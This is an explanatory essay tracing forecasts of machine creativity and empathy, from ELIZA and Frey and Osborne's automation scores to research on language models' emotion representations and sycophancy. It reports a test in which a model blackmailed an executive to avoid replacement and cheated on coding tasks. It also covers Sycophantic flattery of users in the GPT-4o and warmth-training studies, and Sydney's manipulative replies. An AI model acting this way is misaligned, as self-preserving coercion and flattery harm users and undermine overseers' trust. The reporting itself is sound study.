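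The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in 1958 that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without defining the words. In a 1998 email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again. That was generous, since every deadline had passed with its prediction unmet or in dispute. One of the four predictions was about art, which is evidence that early researchers foresaw more than a calculating machine. The main mistake behind the predictions was the assumption that the methods that worked for logic would soon work for everything else.

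### STRIPS and the described world

In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute published STRIPS, a program that planned how a wheeled robot called Shakey could reach a goal. Like the General Problem Solver, it compared the goal with the present situation and looked for actions that would reduce the difference.

STRIPS represents a situation as a list of statements in logic, such as "the box is in room 1". For each action, programmers write down what has to be true beforehand, which statements the action removes from the list and which it adds. Pushing a box through a door, for example, requires the robot to be beside the box and the door to connect the two rooms. The action removes "the box is in room 1" and adds "the box is in room 2". If the robot isn't beside the box yet, the program makes getting there a smaller goal and looks for an action that achieves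 it. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, with each action's requirements met when its turn comes.

If the descriptions are correct, the plan is too. Researchers still use descendants of this notation. But people had to supply the descriptions, and Shakey moved among only a few plain rooms and large blocks. Nobody could write an equally complete list for comforting a friend, because the effect of a remark depends on tone, history and what the other person already suspects.

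### Dreyfus and skills that people can't explain

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked this programme since the 1960s. He denied that human skill consists of following rules, even unconsciously. A learner driver may change gear at a speed the instructor has given, but an experienced driver goes by the sound and feel of the car and may be unable to name a speed. If Dreyfus was right, experts who are asked for their rules will give the ones beginners use, and a program built from those rules will perform like a beginner.

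Hubert and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, developed the argument in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. In *Neuroscience and operations research*, Stuart Dreyfus (2010) summarised their view that in familiar situations the brain acts skilfully through "involved intuition" rather than detached reasoning with symbols and rules.

The Dreyfus brothers agreed with Turing that people can't write down everything they know how to do. This is a strong objection to programs like STRIPS but a much weaker one to machines that learn from examples, since nobody has to state the rules for them. By 2010 Stuart Dreyfus was himself using Bellman's mathematics, which engineers also use to train machines, to describe how a part of the brain learns good actions.

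### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that a program could get people to talk about their feelings while doing hardly any reasoning. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) describes a program that searches a typed sentence for keywords. A keyword triggers a rule that splits the sentence into parts, and a second rule assembles some of those parts into a reply. *Chatbots' Greetings to Human-Computer Communication* (2016) gives an example of such a rule. If the sentence contains "you are", the program replies "What makes you think I am" and repeats the rest. It answers "You are entitled to your opinion" with "What makes you think I am entitled to my opinion?"

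Weizenbaum's most famous script for ELIZA imitated a therapist using Carl Rogers's approach, which often turns a patient's statements into questions. In the conversation he published, reprinted in The Digital Antiquarian's *Eliza, Part 1* (2011), a young woman types that her boyfriend says she is depressed much of the time. ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. When she adds that she is unhappy, it asks whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy. The program has no information about depression or boyfriends beyond the words she has typed.

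People confided in ELIZA anyway and wanted privacy to do so, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. The chatbot developer Richard Wallace, in an account reproduced by Seton Hill University, wrote that Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read her conversations with the program. These stories are second-hand and don't show how many users confided in ELIZA or for how long.

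Jeff Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines, not a companion, and that ELIZA became known as a chatbot largely by accident. Weizenbaum wrote his 1966 paper so that readers would understand the program and think less of it, and he remarked that few programs had ever needed such a reassessment more. Readers can now examine the program for themselves because Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout in his archive and got the program running again on a simulated computer of the period (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025).

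ELIZA followed written rules just as strictly as the Logic Theorist did. Weizenbaum could write those rules because they only had to keep someone talking, which is far simpler than understanding what the person feels. Jefferson had been right, at least for a short conversation, that the signals of feeling were easy to contrive. But ELIZA would have failed Turing's examination on the sonnet, since it could not work out why nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day.

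## Forecasts that placed creativity and empathy last

By the early 2010s programmers could automate some tasks without writing down the rules, because machine-learning programs find patterns in examples. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had argued that a left turn across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that nobody was likely to discover the rules a driver follows. In 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

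In *The Future of Employment* (2013), University of Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers could now, in principle, take over almost any task for which enough data existed. They named three exceptions, or "bottlenecks": creativity, social intelligence, and handling objects in untidy surroundings such as homes. They thought computers were unlikely to replace people in such work over the next decade or two. The first two exceptions turn much of the logical-robot image into a forecast with a rough date, so it can be checked.

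### How Frey and Osborne scored 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's online database of jobs. They gave an occupation a 1 if the computer-controlled equipment of the time could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

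They then extended these judgements to another 632 occupations. O*NET rates how much of various abilities each job requires, and they picked nine ratings to represent the bottlenecks:

- Creativity: originality and knowledge of the fine arts
- Social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others
- Manual work: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces

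A statistical program learned from the 70 occupations how the labels varied with the nine ratings. For any occupation it could then calculate a number f, which is higher the more the job resembles those with a 1, and convert it into a probability:

probability of automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 2 gives about 0.88 and an f of −2 gives about 0.12. Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47% of American workers in 2010. They thought computers could take over these jobs in "perhaps a decade or two" but did not estimate how many would actually disappear.

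Recreational therapists had the lowest score, 0.0028. Mental health social workers scored 0.0031 and writers 0.038. Accountants scored 0.94, and telemarketers had the highest score, 0.99. Telemarketers persuade strangers for a living, but Frey and Osborne argued that some sales jobs involve talking to customers without requiring much social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne expected computers to take over calculation that follows a known procedure and people to keep doing the inventing. They gave tax preparers a risk score of 0.99. Mathematicians also work with numbers but scored only 0.047, because their job is to develop new principles.

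To test the program, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It scored nearly 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that they had labelled jobs consistently, but not that their labels were right. The 47% figure is therefore an extrapolation from expert opinion about 70 jobs.

The program also contradicted some of the labels it was trained on. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as safe, yet the program gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne wanted the program to correct labels that didn't fit the general pattern. But people still wait on tables in most restaurants, so in this case their original label looks better than the program's estimate.

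### Why conversation and creativity looked safe

Frey and Osborne pointed out that computers struggled with social tasks even in text-only conversations. The Loebner Prize, an annual competition based on Turing's imitation game, had rewarded the most human-like chatbots since 1990, but none had convinced the judges that it was human. Frey and Osborne blamed this largely on computers' lack of common sense, which people find hard to put into words but would have to supply to them.

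Their argument about creativity was similar. Programs could already produce new things. AARON had made thousands of line drawings, and David Cope's EMI composed music in the styles of various composers. They thought the difficulty was stating what people value in a picture or a tune clearly enough to put it into a program. Tastes also differ between cultures and change over time.

Both arguments assume that people must put their knowledge into words before a machine can use it. Frey and Osborne had dropped this assumption for driving but kept it for conversation and art, and this was the main flaw in their forecast. Language models pick up a good deal of common sense from text, and the workers who rate their replies can prefer one without defining what makes it better. In 2013, though, no chatbot had become convincing by learning from examples, so it was far from obvious that the method would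 work for conversation.

*The Future of Employment* came close to anticipating how language models would be trained. It said that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need "a database with a richness of knowledge comparable to that of humans" and some way of measuring how subtle its jokes were. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text and post-training on human ratings are rough versions of both.

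### What they changed their minds about in 2023

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, published in October 2023, Frey and Osborne asked whether they had underestimated what computers would soon be able to do. They recalled their remark about humour as a call for a large database of human jokes, which is less than they had originally asked for. They wrote that both requirements had been met, and gave the example of a scene for the sitcom *Seinfeld* that ChatGPT had written for a user. George says that even a monkey can learn a certain sorting method, and Jerry replies that he is a comedian, not a monkey. The script also has the audience laugh, for no apparent reason, when Elaine orders a chicken salad.

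Frey and Osborne conceded most on social intelligence. They now thought that, as a general rule, AI could potentially do any task that people can do remotely. Travel agents had scored 0.099 in 2013, well inside the low-risk group, but Frey and Osborne now expected them to disappear, along with telemarketers and call-centre operators.

Frey and Osborne still thought that work based on meeting people in person was safe. Language models have no bodies, and trust often depends on knowing someone. They cited research showing that some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and suggested that personal relationships help. They expected companies to hand small, one-off dealings to AI and leave valuable long-term clients to people, as Amazon was already doing with the brands it sells.

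This limit has held up well, but it is weak evidence about the models' social skill. Even a tactful chatbot can't meet a client for lunch. People may also want a human regardless of a machine's skill, like the Peabody students who objected to a machine writing their college's message of condolence.

Frey and Osborne also argued that models lack originality because they recombine existing ideas. A model might write another Batman plot, they said, but not *The Seventh Seal*, Ingmar Bergman's film about a knight who plays chess with Death. Marcel Duchamp, who presented a urinal as a work of art in 1917, didn't get the idea from studying impressionist paintings. AI does best when people can tell it what to aim for, and nobody could have described Duchamp's goal in advance.

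That argument is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of a conceptual leap, and even among people, very few make one. It also identifies far fewer workers as safe from automation than the 2013 forecast did. Most writers and designers earn a living from variations on familiar forms, and Frey and Osborne themselves wrote that language models compete with average talent rather than superstars.

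### Whether language models were near their ceiling

The reappraisal also suggested that language models might not get much better. Developers had already used so much text that they were unlikely to find many times more, and AI-written pages could make the web a worse source. GPT-4 had cost over $100 million to train, and nobody knew whether such spending would be profitable. *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI* (Frey and Osborne, 2023), a shorter article published that month, added energy costs as another obstacle and noted that many people expected the steady improvement of computer chips to slow around 2025.

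The suggestion proved wrong. Over the next three years, models improved greatly at mathematics and programming, and technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad came only two years after GPT-4 struggled with three-digit multiplication.

Frey and Osborne ruled out a large expansion of automation only "in the absence of major breakthroughs", and reasoning models may count as a breakthrough. Much of the later progress came from new kinds of training and longer chains of thought, so they may have been right that more text and larger networks would not be enough. But the condition makes the forecast very hard to refute, and they did not estimate how likely a breakthrough was.

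They also wrote in a footnote that developers could potentially fix false statements where a clear test of truth exists, such as by searching the web to see whether a cited article is real. They thought most tasks had no such test. Mathematics and programming, however, have many.

### Dates for essays, songs, theorems and laundry

Occupations combine many tasks, so forecasts about single tasks are easier to check. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has collected such forecasts from machine-learning researchers since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which had 352 respondents and covered 32 tasks, though each respondent considered only some of them. The published date for each task is the year by which the combined answers gave a 50% chance that AI could do it.

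These dates don't fit the logical-robot image very well. The respondents expected AI to write a high-school history essay worth a high grade by 2026. They didn't expect it to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, an American mathematics contest for undergraduates, until about 2050, or to routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish until about 2059.

A school essay is much easier than a research theorem, so the gap between the forecasts for the two doesn't prove that the researchers thought writing was easier than mathematics. They forecast a story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list for 2049, almost the same date as for the Putnam mathematics competition. They seem to have ranked tasks mainly by how few people can do them.

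The survey had no question about comforting or understanding people. The closest task was telephone banking, in which a machine had to serve customers as well as a human operator without annoying them more than the operator would. Respondents expected this by 2024, so they did not consider polite conversation especially far off.

Their forecast for an AI-generated song good enough for the American Top 40 was 2027. In April 2023 a song imitating Drake and The Weeknd spread widely online, although a person had written it and used AI for the voices. Services such as Suno have since turned short written requests into complete recordings. It is hard to judge whether these are good enough for the Top 40, because a hit also depends on fame and promotion.

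Respondents were far too optimistic about laundry, expecting a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as a typical shop employee by early 2022. Robots have since folded clothes in company demonstrations, but there is little public evidence that any of them can keep up with a shop employee.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the averages. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), 14 researchers who answered one version of the laundry question in 2016 gave estimates ranging from one to 100 years for an even chance of success. For the bestseller, the estimates of 15 researchers ranged from ten to 90 years.

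AI Impacts repeated the exercise in autumn 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report answers from 2,778 researchers about 39 tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year. Respondents put six tasks more than ten years away:

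- Replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper: 12 years
- Working out the equations that govern a virtual world: 12 years
- Installing the electrical wiring in a new home: 17 years
- Researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper: 19 years
- Proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish: 22 years
- Solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics: 27 years

All of these except the wiring are mathematical or scientific. The researchers now expected research mathematics to be among the last abilities AI would acquire, which is nearly the opposite of the logical-robot image. This forecast was also too pessimistic. By 2026, about two decades before the new forecast date, AI systems were producing original proofs, although experts had yet to check many of them.

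In 2023, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI would match the top quarter of people in creativity and in social and emotional reasoning by the mid-2030s, according to an opinion article in Deseret News. This was 20 to 25 years earlier than McKinsey had estimated in 2017, so the old dates must have fallen roughly in the 2050s. The revision shows how far chatbots had changed McKinsey's expectations, but it doesn't measure what the chatbots could do.

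| Ability | Forecast | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social tasks done remotely | Frey and Osborne, 2013: unlikely for a decade or two | Too pessimistic; they conceded much of this within ten years |
| Social and emotional reasoning at the level of the top quarter of people | McKinsey, 2017: roughly the 2050s; 2023: mid-2030s | Too early to score |
| High-school history essay | Grace and colleagues, 2016 survey: 2026 | Achieved by about 2023 |
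| Song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2016 survey: 2027 | Complete songs on request; quality disputed |
| Bestselling fiction | 2016 survey: 2049 | Not clearly achieved |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 2016 survey: about 2050 | Far too late, judging by the gold-medal results at the Olympiad in 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2016 survey: about 2059; Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey: 2045 | Original proofs well before either date |
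| Folding laundry like a shop employee | 2016 survey: early 2022 | Date missed |
| Wiring a new home | 2023 survey: 2040 | Still done by electricians |
| Driving a truck | 2016 survey: 2027 | Driverless vehicles in limited areas; most drivers still human |

Each survey date is a 50% estimate, so even good forecasters would see about half of their tasks achieved early and half late. But the errors show a notable pattern, with respondents a few years too cautious about school essays, decades too cautious about mathematics, and too hopeful about laundry.

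### Doing the task and replacing the worker

All of these are forecasts of what machines can do, and employers may not use a machine just because it exists. Frey and Osborne estimated only what was technically possible, although people have often read their 47% figure as a prediction of mass unemployment. American employment has grown since 2013, but that doesn't refute their estimate. Their score of 0.94 for accountants referred to automating the whole job, so software that does some of an accountant's work isn't enough to confirm it.

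Experts find this distinction difficult too. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked the same about every occupation. The combined answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain the gap of nearly 70 years, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and they had told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption in both cases.

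In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Eloundou, Manning and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. Writers, interpreters and mathematicians were among the most exposed occupations, while dishwashers and stonemasons had no exposed tasks. Frey and Osborne had given writers and mathematicians scores below 0.05, dishwashers 0.77 and stonemasons 0.89.

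The order is almost reversed, but the two studies measured different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether any machine, including a robot, could do a whole job. A writer whose work is highly exposed might write faster, or might lose work to less skilled writers who use the same software. Frey and Osborne thought this competition would be important. They compared it to the arrival of Uber, when drivers no longer needed to know a city's streets and hourly earnings fell by about 10%.

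Machines can also replace workers without copying what they do. Frey and Osborne give the example of lamplighters, who carried torches and ladders from one gas lamp to the next. Electric lamps with their own switches made the job so easy that children could do it on their way to school, and then engineers moved the switches to substations. Anyone who judged the job by whether a machine could climb a ladder would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

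The 2013 forecast has held up best for manual work in untidy places. Electricians scored 0.15 and plumbers 0.35, and people still do both jobs. This fits Moravec's paradox, which Frey and Osborne cited in 2023 when they reaffirmed this part of their forecast. They were less successful with other manual jobs. Roofers scored 0.90, and maids and housekeeping cleaners scored 0.69, although Frey and Osborne had labelled the cleaners as safe. They also expected transport workers to be among the first replaced. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but people still drive most taxis and trucks.

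Frey and Osborne's 2023 explanation was that mistakes matter more in the physical world. An invented reference in an essay does little harm, while a driverless car that misreads the road can kill someone. Engineers have therefore had most success where they can simplify the surroundings, as in Amazon's warehouses, where robots use stickers on the floor to work out exactly where they are. That is much harder to do in people's homes.

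## How language models became socially fluent, and how well they do

Frey and Osborne blamed the failure of earlier chatbots on a lack of common sense. Language models got much of their common sense from ordinary writing. People use text to console, flatter, threaten and argue with each other, and they write novels about characters who do the same. A network can't predict such text well without picking up some of how feelings affect what people write.

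### What predicting text teaches about people

Suppose someone writes on a pet owners' forum that their dog died this morning, and the first reply begins "I'm so". A network in pre-training has to predict the next word, which is "sorry". A network that had learned only grammar would spread its probability over "happy", "tired", "sorry" and many other words. If it gave "sorry" a probability of 0.05, its penalty would be about 3.0. A network that also used the news of the death might give "sorry" a probability of 0.6, for a penalty of about 0.5. These probabilities are invented, but over millions of such passages the network does get better at telling bad news from good, even though nobody has labelled which is which.

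Besides recognising grief, the network has to predict how a particular writer would respond to it. A friend would say sorry, an insurance company would ask for the policy number, and a bully might make a joke. To predict all of these replies, the network has to keep track of who is writing, what they want and how the other person feels. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer words a message differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

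Pre-training therefore teaches a range of voices, many of them unpleasant. In *AI with Emotions*, Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) had nine models from 2023 and 2024 answer ten questions in 12 emotional states, each specified only by two numbers, one for pleasantness and one for arousal. A separate program then classified the emotion in each answer. The answers generally matched the requested states better than chance, though the classifier was right only about 59% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than a small version of Meta's Llama 3, so Ishikawa and Yoshino suspect that training matters more than size for this skill.

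### How human ratings select for warmth

Post-training narrows the range of voices. Here are two possible replies to the person whose dog died:

- "You can donate his bed and bowls to a shelter. Throw away any opened food and medicine."
- "I'm so sorry. Fourteen years is a long time. You don't have to decide about his things today."

Both replies are plausible continuations, and the first contains more practical advice, but most raters would probably choose the second. The network that learns to predict their choices gives each reply a score. A common method converts the difference between two scores into the probability that raters prefer one reply to the other, using the same curve that Frey and Osborne used for occupations. If 88 out of 100 raters choose the second reply, the network learns to score it about 2 points higher than the first. Further training then makes the language model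 more likely to produce high-scoring replies, including replies to messages about divorces or lost jobs that no rater has seen.

The method rewards whatever raters like, and people like to hear that they are right. If the owner had blamed the dog's death on a harmless vaccine, a reply that agreed might have pleased a rater more than one that gently disagreed. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied the human ratings behind such training and found that agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater would choose.

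### Emotion representations inside a model

If the argument about prediction is right, a trained network should contain some internal record of emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for such a record in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compiled 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They recorded the activity of the network's artificial neurons as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern, which is characteristic of that emotion, an emotion vector.

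To check whether such a pattern merely responds to emotional vocabulary, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message from someone who feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. They changed only the dose. The "terrified" pattern was much stronger at 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous dose, than at 1,000, so the network had combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

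The network also has one set of patterns for the speaker's emotion and another for the other person's. The researchers found the same patterns when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so the patterns aren't specific to chatbots. This fits the idea that they come from predicting ordinary dialogue.

Another test used eight messages that called for a reply in a different mood. One user had lost a job after fifteen years, another had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and a third had to write a boring report. In all eight cases, the "loving" pattern grew stronger between the end of the message and the start of the reply. The patterns at the start of the reply also predicted its emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than the patterns at the end of the message did (0.59).

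These are correlations, but the researchers also altered the patterns directly. In one scenario, an early version of the model played an email assistant that could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and it did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. Changing the emotion patterns also affected how sycophantic the model was.

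Anthropic was studying its own product, and the model had written the stories that defined the emotions. Some results are also unsurprising. For example, Sofroniew and colleagues say that a much simpler analysis of the words might also have found that similar emotions have similar patterns. The experiments that changed the model's behaviour are better evidence that the patterns matter. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) had reached a compatible result with other models in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. They found that emotion processing was concentrated in particular parts of the network, and that changing how the network represented a situation changed the emotion it inferred.

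None of this work shows that a model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues stress. They also found no sign of a lasting mood. The patterns follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, so when the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions. Stanford's Luo Lab, which studies the brain, called it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in biological brains.

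Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, adds that the patterns come from pre-training and that post-training changes how active they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training strengthened the patterns for "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" and weakened those for "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", which made the model's manner more subdued.

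### Sydney

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine, Bing. Users soon found that it could be rude, needy and melodramatic. One user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot told him that the year was still 2022 and demanded an apology when he disagreed. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose talked to it for two hours and asked about its hidden desires. It said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

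Sydney was closer to the emotional machines of fiction than to Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and its training text probably included many stories about emotional machines. Microsoft explained that very long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes matched the tone of the people addressing it. This makes sense for a system that continues text. After an hour of questions about a machine's secret wishes, the conversation looks like science fiction, and a confession of love is a likely next scene. Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and later relaxed the limit.

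Sydney could produce convincing emotional language, but it failed because its post-training did not reliably keep it in the role of a search assistant.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had the opposite problem two years later. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that many complained. The chatbot praised bad business ideas and congratulated people on decisions that could harm them, such as stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

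In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The usual tests looked good, and trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

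The episode shows the same weakness as the dog example. A thumbs-up records whether a user enjoyed a reply, and a user told that their plan is brilliant may not find out for months that it wasn't.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Developers often make chatbots warm on purpose. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute tested the downsides of this in a July 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. Nature published the final version in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

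The researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained five models, ranging from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version. The warm models made more mistakes on every set of questions.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
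|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, well below the "10 to 30" in the abstract. It grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, but anger and happiness made no clear difference. When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one described coughing as an interesting response.

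Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth therefore seems to have caused the warm models' higher error rates, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

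The warm models still did about as well as the originals on a standard test of mathematical reasoning, which suggests that a model doesn't have to give up some of its logic to become kinder. In these experiments, the warm models became less willing to contradict people. Math problems don't usually test this, because they don't usually involve a sad person who has already suggested a wrong answer.

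Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warmth and inaccuracy go together in the text models learn from. Raters may also reward warmth over correctness. The researchers used a fairly simple training method and acknowledge that companies may have better ones. They also note that skilled therapists can disagree warmly and that examples of such conversations might help models do the same, but they did not test this.

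### Chatbots that deny having feelings

Some companies instead trained their chatbots not to claim emotions. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote rules for an experimental chatbot called Sparrow, including one against claiming to have opinions or emotions. Early versions of ChatGPT regularly answered questions about their feelings by saying that, as an AI language model, they had none.

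There were good reasons for this, since people had confided even in ELIZA, a far simpler program, and a chatbot that claimed to be lonely could exploit people who confided in it. But it also made chatbots seem like the logical robot again, if only on the surface. A user who asked ChatGPT how it felt got an answer that Data might have given, and could then ask it for a love letter and get a passable one.

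The denial is also a product of training, so it is no better evidence about a model's inner states than Sydney's declaration of love. Anthropic warns that training a model to suppress emotional language may leave the underlying patterns in place and teach the model to hide them. That is conjecture, but Anthropic's researchers did find that strengthening the "desperate" pattern could make a model cheat on programming tasks while its written reasoning stayed calm.

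### Scores for empathy and emotional intelligence

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023) was the first widely reported comparison, and appeared five months after ChatGPT's release. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on Reddit. Health professionals, who didn't know which answer was which, preferred the chatbot's in 79% of their evaluations. They rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the doctors'.

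The study, now mainly of historical interest, compared ChatGPT's replies with those of unpaid volunteer doctors on Reddit. The doctors wrote 52 words on average, while ChatGPT wrote 211, and raters tend to favour longer replies. A busy doctor's short Reddit reply is also a poor guide to how that doctor treats patients.

Length can't explain every such result, however. In the Oxford experiments, the warm models' replies were shorter than the original models' replies (734 characters on average, against 877), but people still rated them as warmer.

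*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on five multiple-choice tests that psychologists had designed for people. A typical question describes a situation at work or at home and asks what the person probably feels or what response would be most effective. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the tests' original validation studies.

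The tests were older than the models, so the training data may have included the questions or discussions of them. The second half of the study partly addresses this problem. GPT-4 wrote new questions for all five tests, and when 467 people took the original and new versions, the two were about equally difficult. A model that had only memorised the answers would struggle to write new questions that work. But these tests also reward the answer that experts agree on, and a network trained on enormous amounts of advice should be good at finding it. The format also makes the task easier than real life, since a test-taker only has to choose the best of four responses to, for example, an angry colleague.

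### Small changes to a story

"Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In a classic test, a bag full of popcorn has the word "chocolate" on its label. A woman who has never looked inside reads the label, and a child has to say what the woman thinks is in the bag. Language models from early 2023 could answer such questions correctly. *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the test by making the bag transparent. The woman could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

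The change left most of the words in place, so the model had probably relied on the familiar form of the story. Kosinski (2024) scored models more strictly in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, giving credit for a task only if the model also answered several altered versions correctly, including ones in which the person knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about the level of a six-year-old child. That answers part of Ullman's objection but leaves GPT-4 well below the average adult.

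Models also make some errors because they are too cautious to state an inference they have made. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding hints, irony and false beliefs, but did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. For example, a guest might call the curtains horrible, not knowing that the host has just bought them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but tended to answer that there wasn't enough information to tell whether the speaker knew. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it answered correctly. Its caution may be a result of post-training.

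### Reading emotions and replying to them

A model that reads emotions well doesn't necessarily reply well. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented across perception, cognition, and interaction* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in Chinese and English. In 300 of them, the model had to identify an emotion, predict one, choose the best response to a social problem or judge how serious a suicide risk was. In the other 180, it had to reply to someone in distress. Another model compared these replies in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A higher rating means more wins.

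| Model | Correct answers (English) | Rating for replies (English) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 1079 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 50% | 1080 |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 1089 |
| Kimi K2 | 47% | 1263 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44% | 1164 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44% | 1150 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 891 |

GPT-5 came second at answering questions about emotions and second from last at replying. In English it won only 1.4% of its decided comparisons with Kimi K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one item, a woman had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. The week before, he had reminded a colleague about the colleague's wife's birthday. The best replies pointed out that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and moved on to a list of possible solutions. But its English replies came second for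 helping people manage their emotions, so the low overall rating reflects its manner more than the value of its advice.

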